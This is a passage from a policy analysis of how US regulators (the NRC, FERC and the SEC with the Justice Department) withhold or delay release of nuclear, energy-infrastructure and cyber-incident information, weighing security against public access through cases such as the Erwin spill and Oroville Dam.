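On 15 November 2001, Representative Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked the NRC for a list of the documents, with reasons. In March 2002 the NRC promised him a list of categories once it finished its review, but it had not sent one when he asked again in 2004. It then apologised for an "inadvertent failure" and named eleven categories (NRC 2004), including reactor emergency plans, notebooks that inspectors use to judge risk at each plant, tables of data on spent fuel pools, and documents with facility coordinates. The NRC's chairman, Nils Diaz, didn't explain why the kind of list that might have helped an attacker in 2001 was now safe to send to Congress.

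The agency had already given a FOIA requester more detail about how the review worked in January 2004, when it released a batch of internal papers. The index, NRC's *FOIA/PA-2002-0256* (2004), lists a fifteen-page paper on the search for sensitive information and a summary of items that staff recommended deleting from the web. The batch also included an email about access to the safety analysis report for the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, had written to the public document room about it in March 2002.

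### Four tests for withholding

Staff sent the commissioners draft criteria on 29 October 2001, nearly three weeks after the website closed. The commissioners asked for changes and approved a revised version on 28 May 2002. Because the agency had already removed the documents, staff did not have to show that a document met the criteria before taking it down. They only had to check it against the criteria before putting it back.

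The 2002 criteria were fairly narrow. They covered plant-specific information that would clearly help someone plan an assault, such as drawings showing where safety equipment is, and construction details such as the exact thickness of a wall. A public document could still say that a wall was several feet thick. Staff were to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of withholding information, and release it if the result was uncertain. They were also to consider redacting or rewriting important documents instead of withholding them entirely. Some material, including inspection findings and the locations of licensed facilities, was already public again because so many people wanted it.

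| Date | Who set the test | Test for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Congress, for safeguards information | Disclosure could reasonably be expected to significantly increase the likelihood of theft, diversion or sabotage |
| October 2001 | NRC staff | The information could conceivably help an adversary |
| May 2002 | The commissioners | Release could give an adversary a clear and significant benefit in an attack |
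| October 2004 | The NRC, in a public announcement | The information could be useful, or could reasonably be expected to be useful, to a terrorist in an attack |

The 2004 test was much easier to meet than the 2002 one. A road map or a photograph of a plant's front gate could be useful to a terrorist, but neither would usually provide the clear and significant benefit that the 2002 test required.

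### The online library closes in October 2004

The 2001 review had concentrated on power reactors and some fuel plants. In October 2004 CNN and NBC reported that ADAMS still held floor plans showing where university laboratories, hospitals and businesses kept radioactive materials. NBC camera crews visited some of the sites to show how close they could get.

Scott Portzline, a citizen activist and consultant for Three Mile Island Alert, had also told the NRC about such documents. He said in Nextgov's *National security concerns at issue* that the group had warned the agency many times without getting a response. NRC spokesman David McIntyre said the agency removed sensitive documents whenever it learned of them.

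NRC staff briefed the commissioners' offices on 22 October, and on 25 October the agency closed public access to the whole library, which held about 700,000 records. It also suspended its electronic hearing docket and the staff's documents on the planned nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The agency announced the "useful to a terrorist" test the same day (NRC 2004). McIntyre stated the test more broadly in Nextgov's *NRC library goes off-line*, saying the agency should withhold anything that could "conceivably" be useful.

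Most of the critics agreed that the floor plans should not be online. Lochbaum objected to closing everything to find them, and attributed the closure to embarrassment, not a threat to national security. Paul Gunter of the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, an anti-nuclear group, told Route Fifty (*NRC yanks online docket amid terror concerns*) that the agency could have closed only the records of hospitals, universities and businesses. He blamed the NRC for not clearly defining safeguards information and the newer sensitive category. Diaz replied that the agency had no immediate way to remove the suspect documents without closing the whole system.

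If so, the design of ADAMS made the closure much broader than the danger required. A narrower closure would have required the agency to know which kind of site each record concerned and to be able to close one group without the others. An American Library Association official suggested another partial remedy, an index of the sensitive documents that explained other ways to get access to them. In 2001 the NRC had refused even to list the types of document it had removed.

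The agency restored the waste repository documents on 3 November and planned to restore hearing records next, followed by other reactor documents. It expected records on hospitals, universities and other users of nuclear materials to take longer. It planned to finish reviewing the reactor and materials documents in 2005. In the meantime, the public could request urgent items from the document room case by case. The NRC said the industry had no special access to the library during the closure, although each company still had its own records.

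### The copies that stayed in libraries

Until 1999 the NRC paid more than 80 libraries near reactors and other nuclear sites to keep local public document rooms, which held licensing documents. When it introduced ADAMS, it ended the funding but let the libraries keep the documents, and most did. Some of those documents would have met the new criteria for withholding, so people could still read material at libraries near reactors that the NRC no longer wanted online.

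In its April 2002 memorandum on the criteria, the agency acknowledged that documents might remain available in collections it did not control. When Representative Bart Gordon of Tennessee asked about these documents in 2006, the agency replied that it had no plans to retrieve them (NRC 2006). It said that the libraries held few sensitive documents, that these were old, that plants had since improved their security, and that recovering the documents would cost more than it was worth. It had recently offered to take back collections that libraries no longer wanted. One regional employee had removed the collection from the public library in Pottstown, Pennsylvania, near the Limerick reactors, but the agency returned it because the removal violated its policy.

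Gordon then asked why the NRC had not put the same material back online if the library copies were harmless enough to leave alone. The NRC answered that it was concentrating on recent, relevant and easily accessible information, and could not recover what had been public for decades.

That answer makes sense if the main danger is the aggregation problem, because paper in dozens of separate libraries is hard to search and collect. The NRC had unintentionally created something like the chemical reading rooms, but without the identification checks or the limit on reading. The answer is much weaker if the danger is an attacker who has already chosen a plant, since the nearest library might have what he needs. The withdrawals mostly hurt honest readers who lived far from any of these libraries or needed documents newer than 1999.

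### The spill at Erwin, Tennessee

Nuclear Fuel Services, in Erwin, Tennessee, makes reactor fuel for US Navy submarines and converts weapons-grade uranium into fuel for commercial reactors. In 2004 the Energy Department office that oversees the Navy's reactors noticed details of the Navy work on the NRC's public website and thought the NRC should have protected them. In response, the NRC sealed the records of both companies it licensed to hold highly enriched uranium, Nuclear Fuel Services and BWX Technologies in Lynchburg, Virginia.

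Environmental Nightmares' *Erwin uranium spill cloaked in secrecy* (2007), a repost of a Knoxville newspaper story, says the NRC had marked most of its correspondence with the Erwin company "official use only" since August 2004. According to an Associated Press report carried by CBS News, the agency also withdrew more than 1,740 documents from its public archive and marked the papers describing the policy.

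On 6 March 2006, about 35 litres (nine gallons) of highly enriched uranium solution leaked at the Erwin plant and spread across the floor near an elevator shaft. If enough highly enriched uranium collects in one place, it can start a chain reaction, and the burst of radiation can kill people nearby. The plant closed for seven months.

After its investigation, the NRC ordered changes to the company's licence and gave the public 20 days to request a hearing. Nobody requested one. *Secrecy Shrouds Accident at Nuclear Plant* (Physics Today, 2007) reports that the order, including the notice of the right to a hearing, was marked "official use only". The public therefore could not find out that they had this right.

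The spill became public because the NRC had to report serious events to Congress every year. In spring 2007 the commissioners took a special vote to name the plant in that report, despite the marking. The Associated Press noticed the entry in May, so local people heard about the spill more than a year after it happened. Facing South's *More revelations about Nuclear Fuel Services, Inc* (2007) quotes a description of the plant's escape from a worse outcome as "only a matter of luck".

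The agency reversed itself fairly quickly. On 22 June 2007 the commissioners told staff to reconsider the criteria for withholding information about the two companies. On 19 July the agency released the order, a redacted transcript of a closed meeting with the company in May, and a review of the company's performance, and said it would open a new 20-day period for requesting a hearing (NRC 2007). The order's requirements did not change. A 31 August memorandum directed staff to release the documents on both companies that they had withheld as SUNSI, according to the Center for Effective Government's *NRC to Release Documents on Spill*.

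The Navy's concern was legitimate, because some information about its fuel probably did not belong on a public website. But the NRC withheld everything about the two companies instead of only the passages that worried the Navy. The Federation of American Scientists objected in *Uranium spill hidden from public because of NRC policy* that this hid safety records unrelated to Navy work. According to the NRC's own press release, the order did not identify current security issues, which supports the objection. An official applying section 147 would have had to find detailed security information in the order before withholding it as safeguards information.

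### Getting protected material in a licensing hearing

People affected by a nuclear licence can ask for a hearing and raise specific objections, which the NRC calls contentions. Those who join a hearing this way, called intervenors, can meet the need-to-know requirement for safeguards information because they need it to argue their case.

Suppose a group opposing a new reactor argues that the company's security plan is inadequate and asks to see it. If only the company has the plan, the company decides whether the group's expert has a need to know. If the NRC's staff also have it, the staff decide. If the group disputes the decision, the presiding officer, who runs the hearing, settles it. The expert must also pass the FBI and background checks and follow the same rules on storage and disclosure as everyone else with access.

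This gives intervenors a neutral official who can overrule a refusal, which residents near chemical plants do not have. But intervenors have to explain why they need a document before they have read it, and the company they are opposing may make the first decision. If they win access, they can use the plan in the hearing to check the regulator's work, but they cannot publish what they find or tell the people they represent what is wrong with the plan.

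The commissioners also limited what intervenors could argue. In 2002 they ruled that the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions, did not require them to consider worst-case attacks when licensing a facility. Markey asked how the threat of terrorism could be too speculative for a hearing but serious enough to close a library. The NRC said it had not compared the two and both decisions were consistent with its mission. Each decision can be defended separately, but opponents of a licence lost access to documents because of a risk that the ruling made harder for them to raise.

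The library's closure made hearings harder for everyone outside the industry. The Union of Concerned Scientists asked the NRC to suspend nonessential licensing until the documents returned. The agency refused, saying that many documents were still available and that it could extend deadlines case by case. The watchdog groups did get hearing records placed among the first to be restored. After the Erwin spill, they also got the documents and a second chance at a hearing, but they had no say in the criteria before the NRC applied them.

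### The rules in 2026

Both categories remain in use, and the NRC says they will stay in place until it moves to controlled unclassified information (CUI), a government-wide system for marking sensitive material. The NRC announced the move in 2021, but its *CUI Frequently Asked Questions* still says that CUI "will replace" SUNSI and will also include safeguards information.

An executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations, and several of the changes affect secrecy. Late that year the agency amended the rule that governs which documents it withholds. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025) noted that the NRC made the change without asking for public comment, although it appeared to affect the public interest to some degree. In 2026 the NRC proposed to streamline its procedures for withholding information and, in June, to replace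 some detailed security requirements with more flexible ones, including for organisations that handle safeguards information.

The NRC has also finished a rule that will speed up hearings. The agency will start hearings soon after it accepts a contention, instead of waiting for its staff to finish their technical review, and aims to complete most of them in about a year and the simplest in about six months. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) quotes the chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the rule "preserves public participation while making the hearing process more efficient".

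According to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the rule applies to hearings that the NRC announces from 3 December 2026. Agency staff will no longer prepare a file of documents for each hearing, and the other participants will have to disclose less. The NRC dropped a proposal that would have hurt small local groups by limiting representation by non-lawyers. But an intervenor who wants to read a security plan will have to pass the background checks and resolve any need-to-know dispute on the shorter schedule.

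## Energy facilities: release on request under a non-disclosure agreement

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) licenses hydropower dams, approves interstate gas pipelines and regulates electricity transmission between states. It holds engineering drawings and safety studies for much of the country's energy system, and until October 2001 the public could read many of them. FERC now withholds the sensitive ones as critical energy infrastructure information (CEII), but gives copies to outsiders who show why they need them and promise not to pass them on. The nuclear regulator also applies a need-to-know test to security plans, but landowners, researchers and environmental groups can pass FERC's test, and FERC does not require an FBI check.

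### From a policy statement to a rule

On 11 October 2001 FERC announced that it would no longer give the public easy access to documents detailing the specifications of licensed facilities. Staff first blocked online access to all oversized pages, mostly maps and diagrams, and removed them from the public reference room. They then did the same with other types of document about dams, gas pipelines and transmission lines. In all, they restricted tens of thousands of documents. According to FERC's *Critical Energy Infrastructure Information* (2003), the final rule known as Order No. 630, staff chose the documents by category and did not check each one for information exempt from FOIA.

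Anyone who wanted a missing document had to request it under FOIA. FERC's *Critical Energy Infrastructure Information* (2002), the proposal for a permanent system, reports 188 requests by mid-August 2002. FERC denied 138 of them in whole or in part. It released documents in seven cases because they contained nothing critical. In another 29, staff arranged for the requesters, often landowners or parties to FERC cases, to get the documents from the company or from FERC under a non-disclosure statement.

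FERC concluded that FOIA did not work well for these requests, because it would refuse a landowner with a good reason to see an exempt drawing just as it would refuse a stranger. In February 2003, FERC issued Order No. 630, which created a separate way to request such material. People could still use FOIA if they preferred.

### What counts as CEII

Under the 2003 definition, information about existing or proposed critical infrastructure had to meet four conditions:

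- It relates to the production, generation, transportation, transmission or distribution of energy.
- It could be useful to a person planning an attack on critical infrastructure.
- FOIA exempts it from mandatory disclosure.
- It does more than give the location of the infrastructure.

FERC's definition of "critical" infrastructure excludes very little. FERC first proposed to borrow the definition in the USA PATRIOT Act, which covers systems so vital that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on the country. The final rule covers anything whose loss would "negatively affect" security, the economy, public health or safety. FERC wanted to avoid arguments about which facilities counted, and reasoned that destroying a small one could do serious harm if a larger system depended on it. A year later, it acknowledged that the definition covered virtually every facility it regulated. The Hydropower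 Reform Coalition, which represents river conservation groups, had asked FERC to protect only certain documents about high-risk sites.

The attack condition is also easy to meet, like the similar test that the nuclear regulator adopted in 2004, so the other two conditions provide most of the limits on what qualifies.

In 2003 FERC relied on three FOIA exemptions: Exemption 2 for internal agency matters, Exemption 4 for confidential business information, and Exemption 7 for law enforcement records whose release could endanger someone's life. It argued that the rule could withhold only information that was already exempt. This was formally correct, but it assumed that the exemptions were as broad as FERC believed, and in 2011 *Milner* ended the broad reading of Exemption 2.

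FERC reversed its earlier policy when it left location out of the information it protects. Most of those who commented on the change, many of them energy companies, wanted locations kept secret. FERC refused because an attacker could find most facilities anyway with satellite images, positioning equipment and government maps. People also need to know a pipeline's planned route to take part in its environmental review. At the same time, FERC began to withhold technical details of proposed facilities, because a patient attacker could otherwise collect them before construction and use them afterwards.

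| Treated as location, and public | Treated as CEII |
|---|---|
| Topographic maps showing pipelines and dams | Precise coordinates of equipment and structures |
| Sheets showing a pipeline's route and right of way | Diagrams of valves and piping at compressor stations |
| Site boundaries, building footprints and the extent of a reservoir | Drawings that label which building is the gas control centre |
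| General location maps | Maps of the area a dam failure would flood, and independent consultants' reports on dam safety |

FERC told companies to file the location documents in a separate volume marked "Non-Internet Public". Anyone could read them in FERC's reference room, but the agency would try to keep them off the web. This is a milder restriction than the chemical reading rooms. It makes the documents harder to collect, but a determined reader can still see them.

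By 2016 FERC had changed the wording so that protected information had to relate "details about" energy production or delivery, and the exclusion covered "general" location. A company could also ask FERC to protect a location that was not publicly known, such as a warehouse holding a spare transformer.

### How a request works

Consider a resident who lives below a hydropower dam and wants to know how far the water would reach if it failed.

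The dam's owner files the flood map in a separate appendix, marks each page as CEII and explains why it qualifies. FERC then places the map in a non-public file without ruling on the claim. In 2016 the Hydropower Reform Coalition asked for a way to have FERC review such claims at filing. FERC refused because it receives more than 7,000 of these documents a year. In practice the owner's claim stands until somebody asks for the map.

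The resident writes to FERC's CEII coordinator with their name, address, telephone number, and date and place of birth, and explains in detail why they need the map and how they will use it. Since 2017, they must also explain why they cannot achieve their purpose without it, whether other information would be enough, and how long they need it.

Staff find the map and recommend whether it qualifies as CEII. The owner has at least five business days to comment on the map and on the person requesting it. The coordinator checks the resident's identity and weighs their need against the map's sensitivity. FERC has never listed who qualifies for access, because it says the answer depends on the facts, but it has named landowners, environmental groups, state agencies and energy consultants as requesters who might.

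If the coordinator agrees, the resident signs a non-disclosure agreement. They may use the map only for the purpose they gave, must keep it somewhere secure, and must return or destroy it if FERC asks. They may discuss it only with people who have received the same information from FERC on the same terms. The resident could use the map to plan an escape route, but could not show it to neighbors who had not received it under the same agreement.

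If FERC refuses a resident's request, the resident can appeal to its General Counsel within 20 business days. The General Counsel normally has another 20 business days to decide, and the resident can then go to federal court. FERC aims to answer the original request within FOIA's time limits but does not have to meet them. The CEII process also lacks FOIA's provision that lets a requester go straight to court when an agency misses a deadline.

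The penalties for breaking the agreement are light compared with those for disclosing nuclear safeguards information. In 2003 FERC said it could refuse a violator's later requests and bar the violator from representing others before it. It also promised to act against companies that marked ordinary material as CEII, though it admitted that its power to penalise them was limited.

### Few refusals, and what they leave out

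FERC reviewed the system after less than a year. Its *Critical Energy Infrastructure Information; Notice Soliciting Public Comment* (2004) reports that it had received 126 requests, covering 2,230 documents, by 23 January 2004. FERC had denied only seven in whole or in part. Three of those involved legally privileged material, and in the other four the requester would not accept the non-disclosure agreement. In 13 cases the documents turned out not to be CEII, so FERC could make them public.

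FERC also reported that no participant in its proceedings had complained of being unable to get a document they needed to take part. It said it had received no such complaints from other members of the public "with a demonstrated need."

For people with a recognised need, the new route was plainly better than FOIA, under which FERC had refused nearly three-quarters of requests in 2001 and 2002. But the figures cover only people who applied, and the remark about complaints does not account for people who could not demonstrate a need. The figures also provide little evidence about reporters, whose job is to publish. FERC now has a separate agreement for the media, but all its agreements limit whom the recipient may talk to.

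Several groups had raised this problem before the rule took effect. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press and the Society of Environmental Journalists told FERC that reporters had used such information to expose safety hazards in pipelines. FERC replied that pipeline safety was the Department of Transportation's job, but did not explain how reporters could check that department's work without the records. The American Library Association cited an estimate that insiders carry out 70% of attacks on infrastructure. FERC answered that it was "not prepared to stake the public's safety on this reasoning", and pointed to press reports that computer users whose connections were routed through Saudi Arabia, Indonesia and Pakistan had been studying American utilities online.

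OMB Watch, a group that monitored federal agencies, asked how FERC could treat tens of thousands of engineering documents as law enforcement records. FERC said it had not removed them on that basis and would decide each FOIA request individually. The public therefore had to request, document by document, material that FERC had removed in bulk.

Delays remained a problem for at least one type of record, Form No. 715, an annual report in which utilities describe how they plan and assess their transmission networks. In 2004 FERC admitted that technical difficulties had delayed early requests for the form, and said it had resolved them. In 2016 public interest organisations told FERC that getting the form often took four to six months. FERC, which was then receiving about 200 CEII requests a year, declined to clarify the deadlines.

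### What Congress changed in 2015

Jon Wellinghoff, a former FERC chairman, campaigned publicly about how easily saboteurs could damage the electricity grid. In March 2014 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that an internal FERC analysis had found that losing nine substations could black out most of the country. Industry groups later told FERC that many people believed a former commissioner had improperly disclosed CEII. RTO Insider's *FERC OKs Information Security, FOIA Rules* describes the law that followed as both a vindication and a rebuke of Wellinghoff's campaign.

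The Fixing America's Surface Transportation (FAST) Act, which President Obama signed on 4 December 2015, exempts critical electric infrastructure information from FOIA, so FERC no longer has to fit each grid document into a general exemption. The Act also bars state, local and tribal governments from releasing the information under their own open-records laws. A resident who is refused a document by FERC therefore cannot get it from a state utility commission.

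FERC's *Regulations Implementing FAST Act Section 61003* (2016), known as Order No. 833, put the law into effect. The Act's definition includes whatever already qualified as critical energy infrastructure information under FERC's rules, so FERC put dams and gas pipelines under the same procedure as the grid and renamed the category "Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information". It kept the condition that energy information must already be exempt from FOIA, although a group of transmission customers argued that the Act had made this condition unnecessary. The condition is somewhat circular, because the Act itself exempts the information that the rule covers.

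The Act also limited each designation to five years, unless FERC specifically designates the information again. Industry groups asked for automatic renewal, and one pipeline company wanted protection for the life of a pipeline. FERC rejected both requests as inconsistent with the Act, but it also decided that material would stay non-public after its designation lapsed, until FERC chose to release it. It would normally consider release only when somebody asked for the document. The five-year limit therefore gives a requester an argument for release but does not automatically make documents public, and people who signed non-disclosure agreements remain bound by them after the designation lapses.

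Congress also required sanctions for officials at FERC and the Department of Energy who knowingly and wilfully leak the information. FERC's employees can be dismissed or prosecuted, and FERC refers suspected leaks by its commissioners to the Energy Department's inspector general. Industry groups wanted penalties of up to $1 million a day for outsiders who broke their agreements. FERC noted that the Act did not require sanctions for outsiders, and it left them subject to unspecified civil sanctions. It later denied a request from the Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' trade association, to reconsider its CEII rules, but clarified several points, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Clarifies CEII Rules, Denies Rehearing*.

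### Oroville: safety records behind the label

California's Department of Water Resources owns Oroville Dam, the tallest in the United States, and operates its power plant under a FERC licence. In 2005, while FERC was considering a new licence, three environmental groups warned that floodwater would wash away the bare hillside below the emergency spillway, and asked FERC to make the state reinforce the hillside with concrete. FERC did not require the work.

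On 7 February 2017 a large hole opened in the dam's main spillway. Operators reduced the flow to limit the damage, the reservoir rose, and on 11 February water ran over the emergency spillway for the first time. The hillside eroded so quickly that on 12 February the authorities ordered about 188,000 people to leave.

In the following weeks, reporters and residents asked for inspection records and for the advice of the engineers overseeing the repairs. The state withheld or redacted some of these documents on security grounds, citing the federal CEII rules. The 2003 rule classes independent consultants' reports on dam safety, supporting design reports and flood maps as CEII, so the label applied. But the people living below the dam had just learned that it could fail without an attack, and the non-disclosure route was of little use to them because each would have had to apply separately and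 then keep the answer secret.

It is harder to show that secrecy contributed to the failure. An independent forensic team reported in January 2018 that the state, its regulators and the wider industry had failed over many years to recognise weaknesses in the spillway's design and the rock beneath it. Those bodies had the records and still missed the problem, and there is no good evidence that a resident reading the same reports would have found it. The environmental groups had warned about the emergency spillway, but the main one broke first.

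Still, Oroville weakens FERC's 2003 finding that nobody had shown that the practical benefits of public access outweighed the danger. The outsiders were right about the hillside, and they could make their case because the licensing dispute was public. In 2017 California began requiring the owners of most state-supervised dams to prepare flood maps, which the state now publishes online. FERC's rule treats maps of this kind as CEII.

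### Naming utilities that broke grid-security rules

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid, including cybersecurity standards, under FERC's supervision. When it penalises a utility, it files a notice with FERC. For years, NERC published the notices for cybersecurity violations with the utility's name and some details removed.

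In February 2018 NERC filed a $2.7 million penalty against an unnamed utility after a contractor left data about the utility's systems exposed on the internet. Michael Mabee, a private citizen who campaigns on grid security, asked FERC for the name under FOIA, and the utility turned out to be Pacific Gas and Electric. In January 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations, again without naming the company, which press reports identified as Duke Energy.

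Similar FOIA requests followed, and in August 2019 the staffs of FERC and NERC proposed a compromise. NERC would publish the utility's name, the standards it had violated and the size of the penalty, but keep the details of the violation confidential. Supporters argued that customers and state regulators could not hold a utility to account without knowing its name. Utilities replied that attackers could use the name and the violation to decide where to look for weaknesses, even if the company had already corrected the fault.

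In September 2020 the staffs abandoned the proposal. Instead, NERC would ask FERC to treat its entire filings on cybersecurity violations as CEII, and would stop publishing redacted versions. The public lost the descriptions of violations as well as the chance to learn the names.

In 2016, industry groups asked FERC to presume that all information about compliance with reliability standards was CEII. FERC rejected the idea in Order No. 833, calling it "unduly broad" because it could lead to all infrastructure information being treated as critical, and said a company would have to justify each claim. The 2020 policy covers only the cybersecurity standards, but within that field it comes close to the blanket treatment that FERC had rejected.

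The utilities' argument is strongest while a fault remains uncorrected. Withholding the information only until the company fixes the fault would address most of the security concern, and the nuclear regulator takes a similar approach to security weaknesses at plants. The permanent restriction protects the company's reputation as well as the grid, and outsiders cannot tell how much it protects each.

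### Information that companies volunteer

Most CEII comes from companies that must file it to get a licence or comply with a regulation. The Homeland Security Act, which President Bush signed on 25 November 2002, by contrast dealt with information that companies could lawfully keep to themselves. Owners of power plants, pipelines and computer networks said they would not tell the government about weaknesses in these systems if competitors, reporters or opposing lawyers could then obtain the reports.

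The Act protects information about the security of critical infrastructure that a company voluntarily gives to the Department of Homeland Security with a written request for protection. The department may not release it under FOIA, and state and local governments that receive it may not release it under their own disclosure laws. If the company submitted it in good faith, no one, including the government, may use the submission directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. A federal employee who knowingly discloses it without authority can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their job.

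The public gets much less from this arrangement than from FERC's, because nobody outside government can obtain a volunteered report by showing a need for it and signing an agreement. But the Act does not cover information that a company must file with a regulator, so a dam owner cannot hide a required inspection report by also sending it to Homeland Security. Agencies may also use facts they obtain independently. Critics worried that companies would volunteer embarrassing information to keep it out of court. These limits reduce that danger but do not remove it.

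In July 2002 Senators Robert Bennett, a Republican, and Patrick Leahy and Carl Levin, both Democrats, agreed on a narrower version than the House's. It exempted voluntarily submitted records about threats and vulnerabilities from FOIA, but left out the limits on lawsuits, the criminal penalties and the override of state open-records laws. A Senate committee adopted it, but the final Act followed the House version. Leahy and several colleagues introduced bills in 2003 and 2005 to restore the compromise, but Congress passed neither.

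### Data that companies share with each other

Neither law covers much of the sensitive data that grid companies exchange. FERC's rule applies only to information that FERC receives or produces. When a developer asks a regional grid operator for network models to connect a solar farm, the operator's own agreements govern what the developer may do with them.

In June 2026, six regional grid operators (ISOs and RTOs), two of them Canadian, and eight utilities filed the *Petition for Rulemaking Regarding Improvements to Protections for Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information* (2026) with FERC as the Indicated ISOs/RTOs and Transmission Owners. They noted that FERC had not updated its rule since 2016 and asked it to consider stronger and more uniform non-disclosure agreements, which could include a signed confirmation from a company officer that the recipient follows the terms. They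 also suggested that some information might need more protection than CEII now gets. FERC had made no changes in 2020 when a group of grid planners raised similar concerns about its request form.

The petitioners argue that cyberattacks and requests for data are both increasing. One of their examples is the 2022 breach of Sargent & Lundy, an engineering firm that works on power projects, in which hackers obtained transmission data and model files. The breach supports their case for better security at companies that hold the data, but it is weaker evidence for restricting public requests, because the hackers broke into a contractor rather than requesting the data from FERC.

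## Cyber incidents at listed companies: a delay with an end date

A publicly traded company usually has to announce a serious cyber incident within days of deciding that it is serious. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted this rule in 2023, with an exception for when the announcement itself would be dangerous. The Attorney General can delay the company's report, at first by up to 30 days at a time, and the company must publish when the delay ends unless it is extended. FERC's designations of energy documents also expire, but the documents stay secret until FERC chooses to release them.

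### What a company must report

Before 2023 the SEC had only told companies, in guidance from 2011 and 2018, that its general disclosure rules might require them to report cyber incidents. Some reported them in detail and others barely at all. When the SEC (2023) adopted the rule, it cited evidence that companies were underreporting incidents. It also found that late reports cause investors to misprice shares, and that hackers and employees can profit by trading before the news is public. According to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Adopts New Rules on Cybersecurity Disclosure for Public Companies* (2023), the commissioners approved the rule on 26 July by three votes to two. The duty to report incidents took effect on 18 December 2023.

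The rule added Item 1.05 to Form 8-K, which companies use to report important events between regular financial reports. A company must file the form within four business days of deciding that a cyber incident is material, meaning that a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important. Some companies wanted a numerical threshold, such as a percentage of revenue. The SEC refused because a breach can badly damage a company's reputation without causing an immediate, measurable loss.

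The four days run from the company's decision, not from its discovery of the breach. To stop companies from stalling, the SEC requires them to decide "without unreasonable delay". A company would break this requirement by delaying a board committee's meeting on the question past the usual time, or by rewriting its procedures to allow a longer assessment. But the rule sets no maximum time for the decision, so a company that is still gathering facts in good faith may take weeks.

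The report must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the company. The SEC had proposed requiring companies to say whether the incident was still going on, whether anyone had stolen data and whether the company had repaired the damage. It dropped these items after companies objected that the answers would help attackers. Companies may also leave out technical details about their systems and weaknesses if publishing them would hinder the response. This exemption has no end date, so even a delayed report need not explain how the intruders got in.

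### Who asked for an exception

The SEC's first proposal, in March 2022, contained no delay for investigations, although the agency asked whether the Attorney General should be able to grant one for national security. The SEC received more than 150 letters. The most commonly requested exception was for active law enforcement investigations or threats to national security or public safety. Banks, utilities, defence contractors, Microsoft and Senator Rob Portman of Ohio all asked for one. So did the Council of Institutional Investors and the association of state securities regulators, which otherwise supported the reporting duty.

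The Aerospace Industries Association argued that an announcement could reveal to hackers that the government had discovered them, even when intelligence agencies wanted to keep that secret. The Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' trade association, pointed out that a public report might expose confidential warnings its members hold from the FBI and the National Security Agency.

Many commenters asked the SEC for much more than it eventually granted. Some companies wanted to stay silent until they had contained the attack, and others wanted to decide whether publication would do more harm than good. Several asked for a delay whenever the police thought publicity would make a hacker harder to catch. Banks wanted their own regulators to be able to grant delays, and others suggested letting state or foreign police do so. A few proposed that companies file a secret report with the SEC that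 would become public when the investigation ended.

The SEC adopted none of these. It accepted that announcing an attack in progress might alert the attacker, but once it had removed technical detail from the required disclosure, it thought investors' need for timely information justified the remaining risk. It noted that some companies already announced incidents before they had fixed them. Other agencies may ask the Attorney General for a delay, but the SEC wanted one office to decide so that the system would be workable. It did add public safety to national security as a ground for delay.

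The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Landmark SEC Rule Requires Cybersecurity Risk and Incident Disclosures* objected that these changes did not solve the problem of uncontained attacks. The criticism is partly fair, because a company with intruders still in its network gets no extra time for that reason alone. It is harder to say whether a bare announcement helps other attackers much, and the banks have since raised the question again.

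Other federal rules are more favorable to investigators. Under the rule on stolen health records, any law enforcement official can postpone notices to patients by asking in writing and stating how long the delay should last. When call records were stolen, a Federal Communications Commission rule required phone companies to tell the FBI and the Secret Service, then wait seven business days before telling customers. The SEC made a small separate exception to fit that rule.

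### The announcement must be the danger

The Department of Justice's *Material Cybersecurity Incident Delay Determinations* (2023), published six days before the reporting duty began, explains how the department would decide requests to delay disclosure. The test is whether announcing the incident would threaten national security or public safety, not whether the incident itself does. Serious attacks often endanger the public, but the department thinks that disclosing them does so less often, and that prompt disclosure frequently makes everyone safer.

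If criminals locked a hospital chain's computers and ambulances had to go elsewhere, the attack would endanger patients, but announcing it probably would not, so the chain would have to report on time. A company could have a case for delay if intruders got in through a flaw that has no fix, in software that water utilities also use, because news of the attack might lead other hackers to the flaw. Even then, the department expects most companies to be able to describe what happened in general terms that do no harm.

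The department lists three situations that a company might recognise for itself:

- The attackers used a technique that has no well-known defence, and the report could lead to more attacks.
- The attack mainly affected a system that holds sensitive government information, and the report would expose it to further intrusion.
- The company is repairing critical infrastructure or a critical system, and revealing that it knows about the attack would undermine the repairs.

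The government may know of other reasons for delay. The report might expose a confidential source, or ruin an operation to arrest the hackers or seize their servers. The exception for such operations is narrower than the one the companies wanted. It applies only if the hacking is continuing and itself poses a substantial risk to national security or public safety, so an investigation of a completed theft does not qualify.

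This test is stricter than that of the nuclear and energy regulators, who consider whether a document could be useful to an attacker. The Justice Department has to connect a specific announcement, at a specific time, to a substantial risk. Outsiders cannot check how well it does so, because it does not have to publish its reasons.

### How a company gets a delay

A company that wants a delay contacts the FBI, either directly or through another agency such as the Secret Service or the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the company must describe the type of attack, how the intruders probably got in, what they affected, who may be responsible and how far the repairs have progressed. It must also report when it decided the incident was material and whether it has asked for a delay before.

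The FBI checks its own records, consults other agencies and sends the request to the Justice Department with its assessment. If the department agrees, it notifies the SEC in writing and tells the company how long it may wait. The delay can cover only part of the report. For example, the company might have to say when the attack happened but not what the attackers accessed.

A government agency can also start the process when it learns of an attack and thinks publicity would be dangerous, but it needs the company's agreement. The exception allows a company to stay silent but does not require it to, so the company can still publish under this rule.

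If the Justice Department has not answered a company's request for a delay by the end of the four business days, the company must publish. The department therefore advises companies to call the FBI well before they decide whether the incident is material. SEC staff have reassured companies that talking to the Justice Department does not by itself make an incident material, since companies might otherwise put off the call.

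The delay then proceeds in stages.

| Stage | Longest delay | Ground | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days after the report was due | National security or public safety | Attorney General |
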